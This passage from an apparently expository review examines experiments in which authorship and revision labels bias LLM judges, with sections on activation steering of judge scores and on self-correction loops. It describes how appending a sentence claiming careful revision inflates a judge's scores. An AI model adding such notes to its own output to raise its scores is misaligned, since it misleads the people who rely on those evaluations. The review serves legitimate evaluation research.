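Most of Queneau's styles are judged partly on taste, but anyone can check whether a lipogram follows its rule, which is to avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human work. A few praised it for leaving out the letter "e". People chose it less often when the labels were reversed, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 with true labels. The numbers are small, and repeated runs of one model aren't independent, but the label effect here isn't confined to questions of taste.

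On the Cockney exercise, which has no such rule, the judges went from choosing GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs to choosing it in 35. Under true labels, judges admired Wright's heavy phonetic spelling as a commitment to the accent, but Claude Sonnet 4 found the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were reversed.

To see how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin had three language models code the judges' explanations in the second study for six criteria, such as rule-following, vocabulary and clarity. When an argument about rule-following appeared under both labellings, it switched to supporting the other text 30% of the time, compared with 9% for clarity. Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of the switches favoured whichever text was labelled as human. Haverals and Martin warn that the explanations don't show how the label influenced the choice, because the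 judges chose first and explained afterwards. But the switches do show that a judge can argue in detail about the text even when the label affected its choice.

### Trust in health answers

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, crossed true author with stated author. They took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals and had GPT-4o write a second answer to each. Forty people, nearly all without a medical background, each rated 12 answers on a 5-point trust scale. Their average ratings were:

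| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by professionals** | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| **Written by GPT-4o** | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Overall, people gave 3.80 to answers labelled as human and 3.67 to those labelled as AI. But under the same label, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.22 to 0.25 points higher than the professionals', a larger difference than the label made. The size of the label effect is a little uncertain, because Sun and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.39 in one place and 0.23 in another.

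Eight models then rated the answers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. All eight gave the answers higher average trust ratings when they were labelled as human, and most of the differences were statistically significant. All eight also preferred GPT-4o's answers to the professionals'. Sun and colleagues chart the judges' ratings without giving the values, so the label's effect on the models can't be compared exactly with the 0.13 points for people.

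Two details make the result harder to interpret. The paper gives the human label as "Human Authored" in one place and "Human Professionals" in another. The second wording also implies expertise, which matters for medical advice. The trust score also averages 13 ratings, from credibility and reliability to clarity and ease of reading, so it doesn't show which ratings the label changed. An author's identity could reasonably affect whether a reader believes an answer, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the answer is easy to read.

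### Attention, uncertainty and a placebo label

Sun and colleagues also looked inside six open models while they were rating. When a language model produces its next token (a word or part of one), it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much information it draws from that token. The researchers added up the weights on the label and on the answer, divided each sum by the number of tokens, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

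$$\text{LogRatio} = \log\left(\frac{A_{\text{label}}/T_{\text{label}}}{A_{\text{answer}}/T_{\text{answer}}}\right).$$

Here $A$ is total attention and $T$ is the number of tokens. The result was positive for every model and label, and larger for the human label than for the AI label. Eye-tracking showed a similar pattern in people, who looked more at the label when it was "human" and more at the answer when the label was "AI".

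LogRatio compares attention per token, so it can be positive even when the answer gets more attention in total than the label. Suppose a 10-token label gets 5% of the attention and a 200-token answer gets 50%. The label then gets 0.5% per token and the answer 0.25%, so the LogRatio is positive although the answer gets ten times as much attention overall. Many words in a long answer carry little information, so a short, prominent line may score highly on this measure whatever it contains.

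The second measurement was uncertainty. For each rating, the model assigns probabilities $p(1), \dots, p(5)$ to the five possible scores, and the entropy

$$E = -\sum_{y=1}^{5} p(y)\log p(y)$$

is higher when the probability is more spread out. With natural logarithms, a model that gives 90% to a score of 4 and 10% to a score of 3 has an entropy of 0.33. A 60–40 split gives 0.67. Entropy was generally higher under the AI label. Sun and colleagues interpret this as greater uncertainty, but it could partly be the fall in trust measured in another way. If a model is nearly certain of a 4 under the human label, then any label that moves some probability to a 3 lowers the average score and raises the entropy together.

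Sun and colleagues added a placebo label, which gave the answer's source as the meaningless word "TAG", to separate the effect of a label's meaning from the effect of an extra line. The judges' trust ratings with the placebo were closer to their ratings with the human label than with the AI label, and the entropy was also similar to that with the human label. An extra line about the source therefore can't explain the low ratings with the AI label.

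The placebo usually received the most attention of the three labels, although it gave no information about the author and didn't produce the highest trust. This is evidence against the simple view that a label has more influence when it receives more attention. Sun and colleagues describe attention and entropy as correlates, not causes, and suggest testing for causes by removing or moving the label's tokens. They also caution against equating a model's attention with human gaze.

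### Small effects and a near-null result

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale had four models each write 50 statements on each of 24 topics, from pandemic lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten attributions, giving 192,000 ratings. Compared with no attribution, the label "LLM" lowered Mistral's agreement by 0.85 percentage points, DeepSeek Reasoner's by 0.53 and Grok 2's by 0.34. The label "a person" also lowered their agreement, but by slightly less. OpenAI's o3-mini was the exception already described.

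With this many statements, even a difference of a third of a point can be statistically significant, but it would rarely matter in practice. Average agreement without a label was above 90%, which left little room for a label to raise it but plenty to lower it. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" cut DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 points overall and by 24 on international politics, so the small difference between human and AI labels isn't just a result of an insensitive scale. That difference may still be weak evidence of how labels affect judgments of quality, because a judge can disagree with a well-written statement.

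Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, came closest to finding no effect. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logical accuracy of comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. They labelled the comments "human", "AI", "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance", or left them unlabelled. Whatever the label, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance.

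The judges' ratings varied with the label in the overall statistical test, but the effect was small (a partial eta squared of 0.02), and no two labels received significantly different ratings after correction for multiple comparisons. Nahar and colleagues describe the ratings as "largely stable", which is more accurate than "unaffected". The result held when they asked the models to reason step by step or to act as expert evaluators, and when they tested two smaller open models.

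The labels strongly affected how the 505 people in the same experiment rated comments with fallacies. Their ratings averaged 3.35 under the human label and 3.37 under "human with AI assistance", but 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 without a label. Their ratings of sound comments hardly changed. Nahar and colleagues conclude that label bias in judging fallacies is mainly a human weakness, whereas Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify a human bias. Each conclusion fits the data from its own study, but neither can be true of judges in general.

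The use of newer models can't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the judges that rated human-labelled health answers as more trustworthy. The difference more likely comes from what the judges were asked. Whether a comment relies on a fallacy depends only on its argument, while trust in medical advice depends partly on who gives it. The lipogram result is some evidence against this explanation, since judges there excused an obvious breach of the rules. But those judges were older models, which were poor at spotting individual letters.

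The effect of labels probably also depends on whether the judge scores one text or chooses between two. Labels barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for single comments, but they shifted its choices between pairs of stories by 22 points. A small bias can flip a close comparison, so the underlying biases may differ less than these results do.

### A bonus for humans or a penalty for AI?

A pairwise test with one human label and one AI label can't show which label changed the judges' choices, even with an unlabelled baseline. In Haverals and Martin's first study, judges chose GPT-4's version 19.6 points less often with true labels than with no labels, and 14.7 points more often with reversed labels. Both labels were present each time, so either one could have caused the whole change.

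Direct scoring can distinguish a preference for the human label from a penalty for the AI label, and the evidence so far is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' study, a meaningless placebo source did about as well as a human one, which suggests that judges penalise the AI label. For three of Germani and Spitale's four judges, agreement was also lower under the AI label than under no label, although the human label lowered it too. By contrast, people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment treated unlabelled fallacies much like those attributed to AI and were more lenient when a human was the stated author.

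Haverals and Martin suggest that AI judges learn to mark down work labelled as AI from text in which the word "AI" appears next to criticism, and from training that rewards them for matching human preferences. Sun and colleagues also suspect preference training. But copying people can't be the whole explanation, because the judges reacted far more strongly than people did to labels on literary exercises and far less strongly to labels on fallacies. None of these experiments compares the label effect in the same model before and after preference training, which would test that explanation directly.

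## Does calling a response revised or improved raise its score?

A claim of revision can raise a response's score considerably, but the clearest evidence comes from one small judge. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) appended a sentence about careful revision to otherwise unchanged answers, and Llama 3.1 8B scored them about 0.8 points higher out of ten. Stronger judges may react much less, but the published figures don't show how much less. In an older experiment, judges saw the actual revision history, including the first draft. Four raised their scores slightly and two lowered them.

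### Scores with and without the revision history

Ye and colleagues ran the older experiment in 2024 on 500 questions: 150 from CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), 150 from a Quora dataset and 200 from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Each model answered the questions, then was asked to polish its own answers and make them "better and more complete". The same model then scored the first answer, the polished answer alone, and the polished answer with the conversation that had produced it, each from 1 to 10.

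| Judge | Polished answer alone | With its history | Change | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 | 5.80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 | 1.66% |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 | 3.33% |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 | 1.15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 | 2.17% |
| Qwen2 72B | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 | 1.33% |

The six changes average very close to zero, and both falls are larger than any of the rises. Yet Ye and colleagues write that the judge "consistently scored refined answers higher". If they mean that the history raised scores, the table contradicts that. They may instead mean that refined answers scored higher than first drafts, but they don't publish average scores for the drafts. Refined answers may also be better, in which case higher scores wouldn't be a bias.

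The error rate does not show whether a judge's scores rose or fell. ChatGPT and GPT-4o, which have the two highest error rates, were the only two judges that scored revised answers lower. A reader who saw only the error rates could easily conclude that they favoured those answers the most.

Ye and colleagues don't test whether these changes could be due to chance, and they used a temperature of 0.7, at which a judge's scores vary between runs. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions, each average in the table has a standard error of about 0.07. The two falls would then be much larger than chance would be likely to produce, GPT-4 Turbo's and Claude's rises would be a little over two standard errors, and the other two could easily be noise. The evidence that a visible history lowers some judges' scores is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that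 it raises others'.

The score rises in the paper's worked example, which asks where John might be living if he has to dig a well. GPT-4o's first answer broke off at a comma, and GPT-4o gave it a 6, partly for that reason. The polished answer finished the sentence and added another about self-sufficiency, which raised the score to 7. When GPT-4o also saw the conversation history, it gave the polished answer an 8. Its explanations for the 7 and the 8 are nearly the same. In both, it described the answer as correct and helpful but short on innovation, without mentioning that it was a revision. Ye and colleagues use this case to illustrate a bias that judges don't acknowledge, but the rise isn't typical even of GPT-4o, whose scores fell on average when it saw the history.

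A flaw in the judging prompt may have affected the result. The prompt refers to a high-quality reference answer and reserves scores of 7 and 8 for responses of similar quality, but the printed template includes no such answer. In the well example, when GPT-4o was shown the history, it wrote that the response "does not exceed the reference answer in quality". It may have been repeating the instructions, or it may have mistaken the first draft for the reference, in which case showing the history also changed what it compared the response with.

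### One sentence added to the same answer

Xu and colleagues tested refinement labels without changing the answers. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to graduate-level science and social reasoning, and had a pool of six models write one answer to each question. They then appended a note to the answers. The favourable note was "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined." The unfavourable one was "This is raw AI output that has not been reviewed by any human."

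Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10 and were told that only truly exceptional answers deserve a 7 or higher. Xu and colleagues report results by label only for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives that model's average scores for all 4,500 answers and includes two notes about earlier reviewers for comparison.

| Label on the answer | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | |
| Carefully revised and professionally refined | 6.61 | +0.77 |
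| Raw AI output, unreviewed | 5.27 | −0.57 |
| "GPT-4:" before the answer | 5.85 | +0.01 |
| "GPT-2:" before the answer | 5.46 | −0.38 |
| Most reviewers rated it highly | 5.38 | −0.46 |
| Few reviewers rated it highly | 4.28 | −1.56 |

With so many answers, the standard error of each difference in average score is only about 0.02 points, so chance can't explain the gain from the revision claim. Xu and colleagues tested seven kinds of favourable change, including invented citations and more scholarly wording, and no other raised the average by more than 0.17 points. The note about satisfied reviewers lowered the judge's scores, so praise alone doesn't explain the gain.

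The effect also depended on the subject. The revision claim raised scores by 0.41 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and by 1.15 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The penalty for "raw AI output" was also smallest on GSM8K, at 0.31 points, and largest on GPQA, at 0.85. This may be because a small judge can check simple arithmetic itself but has to rely on the note when it can't check the science.

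The judging prompts could have produced a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues describe judges that receive a question and an answer, but their printed prompts have a slot only for the answer. Without the question, a worked arithmetic solution still makes some sense, but an answer that picks option B from an unseen list makes much less. A note about careful revision may be one of the few clues to that answer's quality. If the judges didn't see the questions, the experiment overstates the note's effect in ordinary use.

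Both notes convey more than whether the text was revised. "Professionally refined" suggests that an expert worked on the text, and judges in other experiments favoured expert labels. The unfavourable note describes the text as unrevised, written by an AI and not checked by a human, so the loss of 0.57 points can't be attributed to the lack of revision alone. A cleaner test would compare "this is a first draft" with "this is a revised version", without mentioning professionals or AI.

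Both notes also appeared inside the markers that enclose the response, so the judge may have read them as part of the answer, as if the writer were assessing their own work. Xu and colleagues didn't include a neutral note, like the meaningless source that Sun and colleagues used, to measure the effect of adding any sentence at all. But the favourable and unfavourable notes are similar in length and appear in the same place, and the same answers scored 1.34 points higher with the favourable note than with the unfavourable one. The content of the notes must account for most of that gap.

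### GPT-4 and GPT-2 as labels

The same experiment also swapped model names as provenance labels. Llama's scores were 0.39 points higher under "GPT-4:" than under "GPT-2:", and nearly all of that difference came from the "GPT-2:" label, which names a model from 2019, lowering scores. It lowered them on every benchmark, by amounts ranging from 0.18 points on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, to 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. The effect of "GPT-4:" varied between −0.11 and +0.13 points, and most of those differences could be noise.

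Part of the reason may be that Llama already scored unlabelled answers as the work of capable models. Capable models had written them all, and the answers probably read that way. The GPT-4 label would then have added little information, while the GPT-2 label would have conflicted with how the answers read. If so, a prestigious name could raise scores more on a text that looks amateurish, but the experiment didn't test this.

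Xu and colleagues see a broader pattern, in which judges start from a default score and lower it for unfavourable cues more readily than they raise it for favourable ones. The model names and the notes about reviewers fit this pattern, but the refinement labels don't. On all nine benchmarks, the claim of revision raised scores more than the "raw AI" note lowered them.

### How much do stronger judges react?

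For the other six judges, Xu and colleagues publish only averages across several kinds of change, calculated on a test subset of 2,700 questions.

| Judge | Average effect of favourable changes | Average effect of unfavourable changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.24 | −0.85 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.18 | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.15 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.10 | −0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.08 | −0.61 |
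| DeepSeek V3 | +0.07 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

The three small open models at the top were affected most and GPT-4.1 least, so the revision claim probably also had less effect on GPT-4.1. How much less depends on which changes the averages include. According to one appendix, the favourable column covers five kinds of change and leaves out the two that lowered Llama's scores. If so, the five effects on GPT-4.1 would add up to only 0.10 points. For the revision claim to raise GPT-4.1's scores by 0.77 points, as it did Llama's, the other four changes would have to lower them by 0.67 in total, whereas on Llama those four raised scores by 0.36.

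Another appendix describes the GPT-4.1 figure as an average over all seven kinds of change, six of which had small or negative effects. The seven effects would then total 0.14 points. The two kinds that the five-part average leaves out together lowered Llama's scores by 0.65 points. If they lowered GPT-4.1's scores as much, the revision claim could have raised them by 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on the effects of the other four kinds. The two descriptions can't both be right, so GPT-4.1's near-zero average is weak evidence that it ignored the revision claim.

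The unfavourable changes lowered the scores GPT-4.1 gave by more under a lenient prompt that asked only for a fair judgement. The average score it gave without labels rose from 5.27 to 8.46, and the average penalty roughly doubled, from 0.36 to about 0.75 points. Asking it to reason step by step before scoring made little difference to the penalty under either prompt. The size of the effect in points may not carry over from one prompt to another, even for the same judge and the same answers.

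### A claim of revision or a visible first draft?

The two experiments tested different things, which may be why their results seem to disagree. The revision claim raised Llama's scores by 0.77 points, while the revision history changed six other judges' scores by roughly zero on average. There are four possible conditions, because an experiment can tell the judge that a response is a revision, show it the earlier draft, do both, or do neither.

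| | No claim of revision | Claim of revision |
|---|---|---|
| **First draft hidden** | Baseline in both experiments | Xu and colleagues |
| **First draft shown** | Neither experiment | Ye and colleagues |

Ye and colleagues both told the judge that the answer had been revised and showed it the draft, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. Seeing the draft could raise the final answer's score, because a weak first attempt makes the second look better by comparison. It could also lower the score, for instance if the judge penalizes the answer for changing little or for repeating the draft. The effects of the claim and the draft can largely cancel. If, for example, the claim added 0.4 points and the draft took away 0.5, the score would fall by only 0.1, and the experimenter might conclude that revision doesn't affect the judge's scores.

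The missing condition would show the judge both texts without saying that one came from the other, perhaps by presenting the draft as another assistant's answer to the same question. Comparing it with the bottom-right condition would measure the effect of the claim when a draft is visible. The two experiments also use different judges, prompts and answers, so running all four conditions in one might still not reproduce the results of the other. The request to make an answer "better and more complete" is also a weaker recommendation than a note that professionals have refined it.

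### Scoring inside a revision loop

In a self-correction loop, the judge usually sees true labels, because the later responses really are revisions. The label's effect on the score is then mixed with any real improvement. If a judge that reacts like Llama scores the first draft without a label and the second with the note that Xu and colleagues used, the score rises by 0.77 points even when the revision has changed nothing. A developer who stops the loop at a fixed score will stop too early, and one who reports the gain from each round will overstate it.

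The note can also affect which response the loop returns. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a judge criticises a response, a model revises it in response, and the judge picks the best version at the end. With $N$ initial responses and $M$ rounds of revision for each, the judge chooses among $N(M+1)$ candidates. The benchmark uses one initial response and nine revisions. It compares the winner's performance with that of the best of ten independent responses, and with that of the response the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

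That benchmark measures whether the judge's criticism helps, and its comparisons would be hard to interpret if the final choice depended on labels. If all ten versions are equally good, the unrevised one should be chosen 10% of the time. But suppose the judge's scores for each version are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and a label adds 0.77 points to each of the nine revisions. The unrevised version is then chosen only about 2.5% of the time. When revision has made the answer worse, the same bonus can cause the loop to discard its best version.

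If the previous round's score also stays in the prompt, it influences the judge separately from the claim of revision, because it gives the judge a specific number to stay close to. The history that Ye and colleagues used included the conversation but no scores.

### What the label changes inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also examined what happens inside the model when it reads these labels. Llama 3.1 8B processes a prompt in 32 layers. After each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of 4,096 numbers that the next layer works on. The researchers recorded the activation of the last token before the score, both for the original answer and for the altered one, and took the difference at each layer $l$:

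$$\Delta h_l = h_l^{\text{altered}} - h_l^{\text{original}}.$$

On a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 25, the unaltered answers formed a tight cluster, and most of the altered ones lay far from it, whether the change was favourable or unfavourable. The clusters didn't match the scores or the benchmarks. This separation alone isn't evidence of bias, because an extra sentence just before the score will change the activation even if the judge ignores it. Xu and colleagues could tell unfavourably altered answers from originals almost perfectly, including those whose scores hadn't changed.

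Xu and colleagues next looked for the part of the displacement that goes with a change in score. For each kind of label, they kept only the answers whose score had moved at least two points the expected way, and summarised the displacements as a single direction $v$. This is a simplification, since for the revision claim at layer 25 the main direction accounts for 44% of the variation among the displacements, and five directions together account for 87%. The directions for different labels became more distinct in the deeper layers. The direction for the revision claim was partly similar across Llama, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. After aligning the models' activations, they found cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

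### Steering the score

To test whether the direction affects the score, Xu and colleagues took answers with no label and added the direction to the activation at one layer,

$$h'_l = h_l + \alpha v,$$

then let the remaining layers run as usual. They chose the strength $\alpha$ to shift scores as far as possible without making the judge's output invalid or scrambling its ranking of the answers too much. They measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of points by which one set of scores must move to match another.

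| Direction taken from | Shift with that direction | Average shift with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of careful revision | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| "Raw AI output" note | 1.13 | 0.18 |

The first direction raised scores and the second lowered them, although the judge read no label. The random directions had the same length and were applied at the same layer, so the shift isn't just the result of a large disturbance. Xu and colleagues write that random directions had at least ten times less effect, but their figures for six kinds of change give ratios between about 6 and 11, with only one above ten.

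They then subtracted the direction from answers whose scores an unfavourable label had lowered by at least two points. For the "raw AI output" note, this closed 52% of the gap between the lowered and original scores, or 45% when they estimated the direction from one set of answers and tested it on another. The paper describes this as "restoring baseline scoring", which is too strong for a method that undoes about half of the shift. They tested subtraction on only three labels, all unfavourable, so they haven't shown that subtracting the revision direction removes the bonus for a claim of revision.

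A simpler explanation is that the direction mostly encodes a lower score, whatever the reason for it. Xu and colleagues built it from answers whose scores had changed sharply, and the strongest effects came at layer 31, near the model's output. Adding such a direction would lower the score of any answer, and subtracting it would raise it. The random controls can't rule this out, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions hardly ever lines up with the one that sets the score.

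They therefore repeated the test with directions taken from other labels. The direction for the "raw AI output" note had shifted scores by 1.13 points. When they replaced it with directions from three other unfavourable changes, scores shifted by an average of 0.51, well above the 0.18 for random directions. Nearly half of the effect may therefore come from something the labels share, perhaps a general tendency to lower the score. The rest seems to be specific to the note. They didn't run this check for the claim of revision.

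The steering results cast some doubt on the size of the original effect. In the steering test, Xu and colleagues report that adding the revision claim as text shifted scores by 0.38 points on the Wasserstein measure. That distance can't be smaller than the difference between the average scores with and without the claim, which they put at 0.77. The steering test used a subset of the questions, but the smallest gain on any benchmark was 0.41, so a different mix of benchmarks can't explain the mismatch. For the "raw AI output" note, the two figures agree closely, at 0.59 and 0.57. The revision claim clearly raised Llama's scores, but the true gain could be nearer 0.4 points than 0.8.

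The directions also helped predict which unfavourably altered answers would lose at least a point. A simple model using only the activations did this with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen answer that loses at least a point as more at risk than a randomly chosen answer that doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o mini, given only the answers' text, reached about 0.63.

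From the steering results, Xu and colleagues conclude only that moving the activation along these directions is enough to change the score. The results don't establish that a judge normally arrives at a biased score this way when it reads a label. The label could act through other parts of the network, and the directions could be one of several routes to the same result. To test this, they suggest methods such as path patching, in which researchers copy selected internal signals from a run with the label into a run without it and see which ones reproduce the change in score.

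## Is it a mistake for a judge to follow the label?

Whether it is a mistake for a judge to follow the label depends on what the score is for and how much the label changes it. If a judge can't assess a response reliably from its text, information about who wrote it can make the score more accurate. But a benchmark that compares models needs scores that don't depend on the models' reputations. Some label effects also look too large to be a reasonable use of evidence.

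### The case for using the label

Suppose a response reads like a 6 out of 10, but the judge knows that its source typically earns 3. It may really be a 6, or it may be a weaker response that the judge has overrated. The standard way to combine the two pieces of information is a precision-weighted average,

$$\hat{q} = \frac{x/\sigma^2 + m/\tau^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2},$$

where $x$ is the quality as the judge reads it, $\sigma$ is the typical reading error, $m$ is the source's average and $\tau$ is the spread of its responses around that average. If both the errors and the source's responses follow normal curves, this is the best estimate available.

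With a reading error of 1 and a spread of 2, the text has a weight of 1 and the label a weight of 0.25, so the estimate is $(6 + 0.75)/1.25 = 5.4$. With a reading error of 0.3, the text's weight rises to 11.1 and the estimate is 5.9. The label cuts the typical error from 1 to 0.89 in the first case but leaves it at about 0.3 in the second, so a judge that reads well gains little from the label.

The label's share of the total weight is $w = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$, which is 0.2 for the poor reader and 0.02 for the good one. If two sources have the same spread, swapping their labels should change the score by $w(m_1 - m_2)$. If the sources average 7 and 3, the change is 0.8 points for the poor reader and 0.09 for the good one. The change should never exceed the real gap between the sources' averages, and it should be larger when quality is harder to read.

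### Do labels matter more where quality is hard to read?

Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges with labels for the source, the date and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Across all judges and labels, the average size of the verdict shift was about 23 points on LitBench's stories and 18 on ELI5's factual explanations. They suggest that judges rely more on labels for stories because literary quality is more uncertain. The gap between stories and explanations is wider when only the "human" and "LLM" labels are compared. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3, the shift between these two labels averages 15 points on stories and 6 on explanations.

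Date labels had the opposite pattern. For the five judges other than Claude 3 Haiku, labelling one text as new and the other as old shifted verdicts by an average of 30 points on explanations and 20 on stories. The formula can still fit this result, because $m_1 - m_2$ may also differ between explanations and stories. For example, an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but a story needn't be worse for being that old. But if the formula can fit either pattern, neither result tests it strongly.

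Gender labels moved verdicts by only −6 to +4 points, with no consistent direction. Judges that used labels as evidence would be expected to show this pattern, since an author's gender is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. Developers may also have trained the models not to discriminate by gender, which would produce the same result.

Even the overall difference between the datasets could have another cause. The stories in a pair may have been closer in quality than the explanations in a pair, which would make verdicts on the stories easier to flip.

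Ye and colleagues make a similar comparison and report more bias on preference data than on factual data. They suggest that answers in the preference data differ less in quality. However, averaging their published rates over the six judges and subtracting rerun noise gives a different result.

| | Factual data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed with the added bias | 14% | 22% |
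| Verdicts that changed on a plain rerun | 1% | 10% |
| Difference, in points | 13 | 12 |

Subtracting rerun noise almost eliminates the difference between the datasets, but it also tends to understate effects on close decisions, so judges may not be equally vulnerable on both. The two columns also cover different biases. Ye and colleagues tested longer answers, logical errors and emotional wording on factual data, and model names, majority opinion and four other biases on preference data. Most of the factual average comes from emotional wording.

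Xu and colleagues' results are easier to compare because they used the same labels on nine benchmarks. Saying that an answer had been revised raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores more on graduate-level science than on school arithmetic, as the theory predicts. But the "GPT-2" label lowered scores by 0.49 points on the graduate-level questions and by 0.55 on everyday commonsense ones. A note that few reviewers had liked the answer lowered scores by 1.38 points on the graduate-level questions and by 2.46 on the commonsense ones.

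The prediction therefore has some support, but not from every label. A better test would measure the judge's error on each unlabelled item against a known correct score, then check whether the label effect grows with that error.

### When reputation doesn't belong in the score

One objection to using labels as evidence is that the judge was asked about the text. An examiner could estimate a pupil's ability more accurately by looking up past marks, but an exam mark should reflect what the pupil wrote this time. The objection is weaker when the question is whether to trust medical advice, because the answer depends partly on the adviser's qualifications.

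Labels can also be false or self-serving. If only half of the responses labelled as expert work come from experts, the label is about half as informative. And once writers learn that judges give higher scores to work labelled "expert", they have a reason to add the label. In a label swap, the experimenter assigns labels without regard to quality, so they carry no information about it, but the judge can't detect this. A label swap shows that labels influence the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge reasons badly from the information in the prompt.

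The objection matters most for benchmarks. Suppose a developer has improved a model so that its responses now deserve an average of 6, but its name is still associated with a 3. A judge that gives the name a weight of 0.2 will give an average score of 5.4. Over 100 responses, the judge's reading errors largely cancel, leaving a standard error of about 0.1. The 0.6-point pull towards the old reputation doesn't cancel, because it lowers every score. Following the label would have helped with single responses if the reputation were accurate, but here it leaves a fifth of the model's improvement out of the average score.

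When a judge has already adjusted a score for the source's reputation, a reader can mistakenly adjust it again. The earlier response read like a 6 and received 5.4 after the judge allowed for its source. A reader who knows that the source typically earns 3, and who assumes the 5.4 reflects only the text, will lower it to 4.9, even though 5.4 is still the best estimate.

### Do the penalties and rewards make sense?

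If a judge used labels only as evidence, its score for an unlabelled text would be the average of its scores under each possible label, weighted by how likely it thought each label was. The model names tested by Xu and colleagues fit this pattern. "GPT-4" raised Llama's scores by 0.01 points and "GPT-2" lowered them by 0.38. With only those two possibilities, the changes would balance if the judge thought about one in 40 unlabelled answers came from GPT-2. That is plausible, so a large penalty for a bad name and almost no reward for a good one needn't be irrational.

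Almost every statement comes from a person or an LLM, so a judge that treats the label as evidence should score an unlabelled statement between the two labelled versions. Germani and Spitale's results for opinion statements don't fit this. Three of their four judges agreed less with a statement under either label than with no label, and o3-mini agreed more. These effects were all below one percentage point, however.

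Giving higher scores for a claim of careful revision is harder to defend. A writer has an obvious reason to make that claim and little reason to admit that an answer is raw AI output, so the admission should affect a sceptical judge's scores more, but Llama's scores changed more in response to the claim. They also fell when a note said that most reviewers had rated the answer highly. Distrust of self-promotion could explain that drop, but the same distrust should then have applied to the claim of revision.

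Some effects are very large. Qwen3's choices between stories shifted by 74 points towards the author labelled "educated", so it picked that author's story in 87% of its judgements. This would be a sensible use of evidence only if Qwen3 could barely tell the stories apart by quality, or if uneducated authors wrote far worse stories.

A label can also shift a judge's scores in the wrong direction. In Sun and colleagues' health study, all eight judges rated GPT-4o's answers above those of professionals, yet they trusted an answer more when it was labelled "human". If their ratings of the texts were right, the AI label should have raised trust. But the judges may have had good reason to favour the human label if the professionals were more accurate in ways the judges couldn't check.

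### What human raters made of the same notes

Xu and colleagues recognised that their notes might be legitimate evidence of quality, so they tested whether people reacted to them too. For each of four kinds of note, including the refinement notes, three computer-science graduate students compared 250 pairs of answers, one with the note and one without. They rated each pair from 1 (the answer with the note is much worse) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better).

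For refinement notes, the average was 2.99 for overall quality and between 3.00 and 3.03 for factual consistency, coherence and completeness. Xu and colleagues had decided beforehand to count anything within 0.30 of 3 as equivalent, and all four averages were well inside that range. They conclude that the judge's penalties went beyond anything a competent reader would apply.

But the raters could compare both versions and see that the answer was identical, whereas the judge scored one version at a time. A rater who can see that two texts are the same doesn't need a label to compare their quality. Even someone who used labels perfectly as evidence would give the pair a 3, so the result can't show that the judge was wrong to use the note when it had only one version.

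The margin was also wide, at 0.30 points, or 7.5% of the range of a 1-to-5 scale. The judge's 0.57-point penalty for "raw AI output" is 6.3% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale, so a human reaction as large as the judge's could have counted as equivalent, though the actual average was much closer to 3. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether the pairs used the favourable note, the unfavourable one or a mixture. If they used a mixture, opposite reactions could have cancelled out. They left model names out of this test, so it provides no evidence about the "GPT-4" and "GPT-2" labels.

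Labels change how much people trust content when they have no identical copy to compare. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the effect in its title and cites earlier experiments that found it with identical texts. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) cites another experiment in which users trusted content less when it had an AI label, although its quality was the same. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were more lenient towards fallacies labelled as human work.

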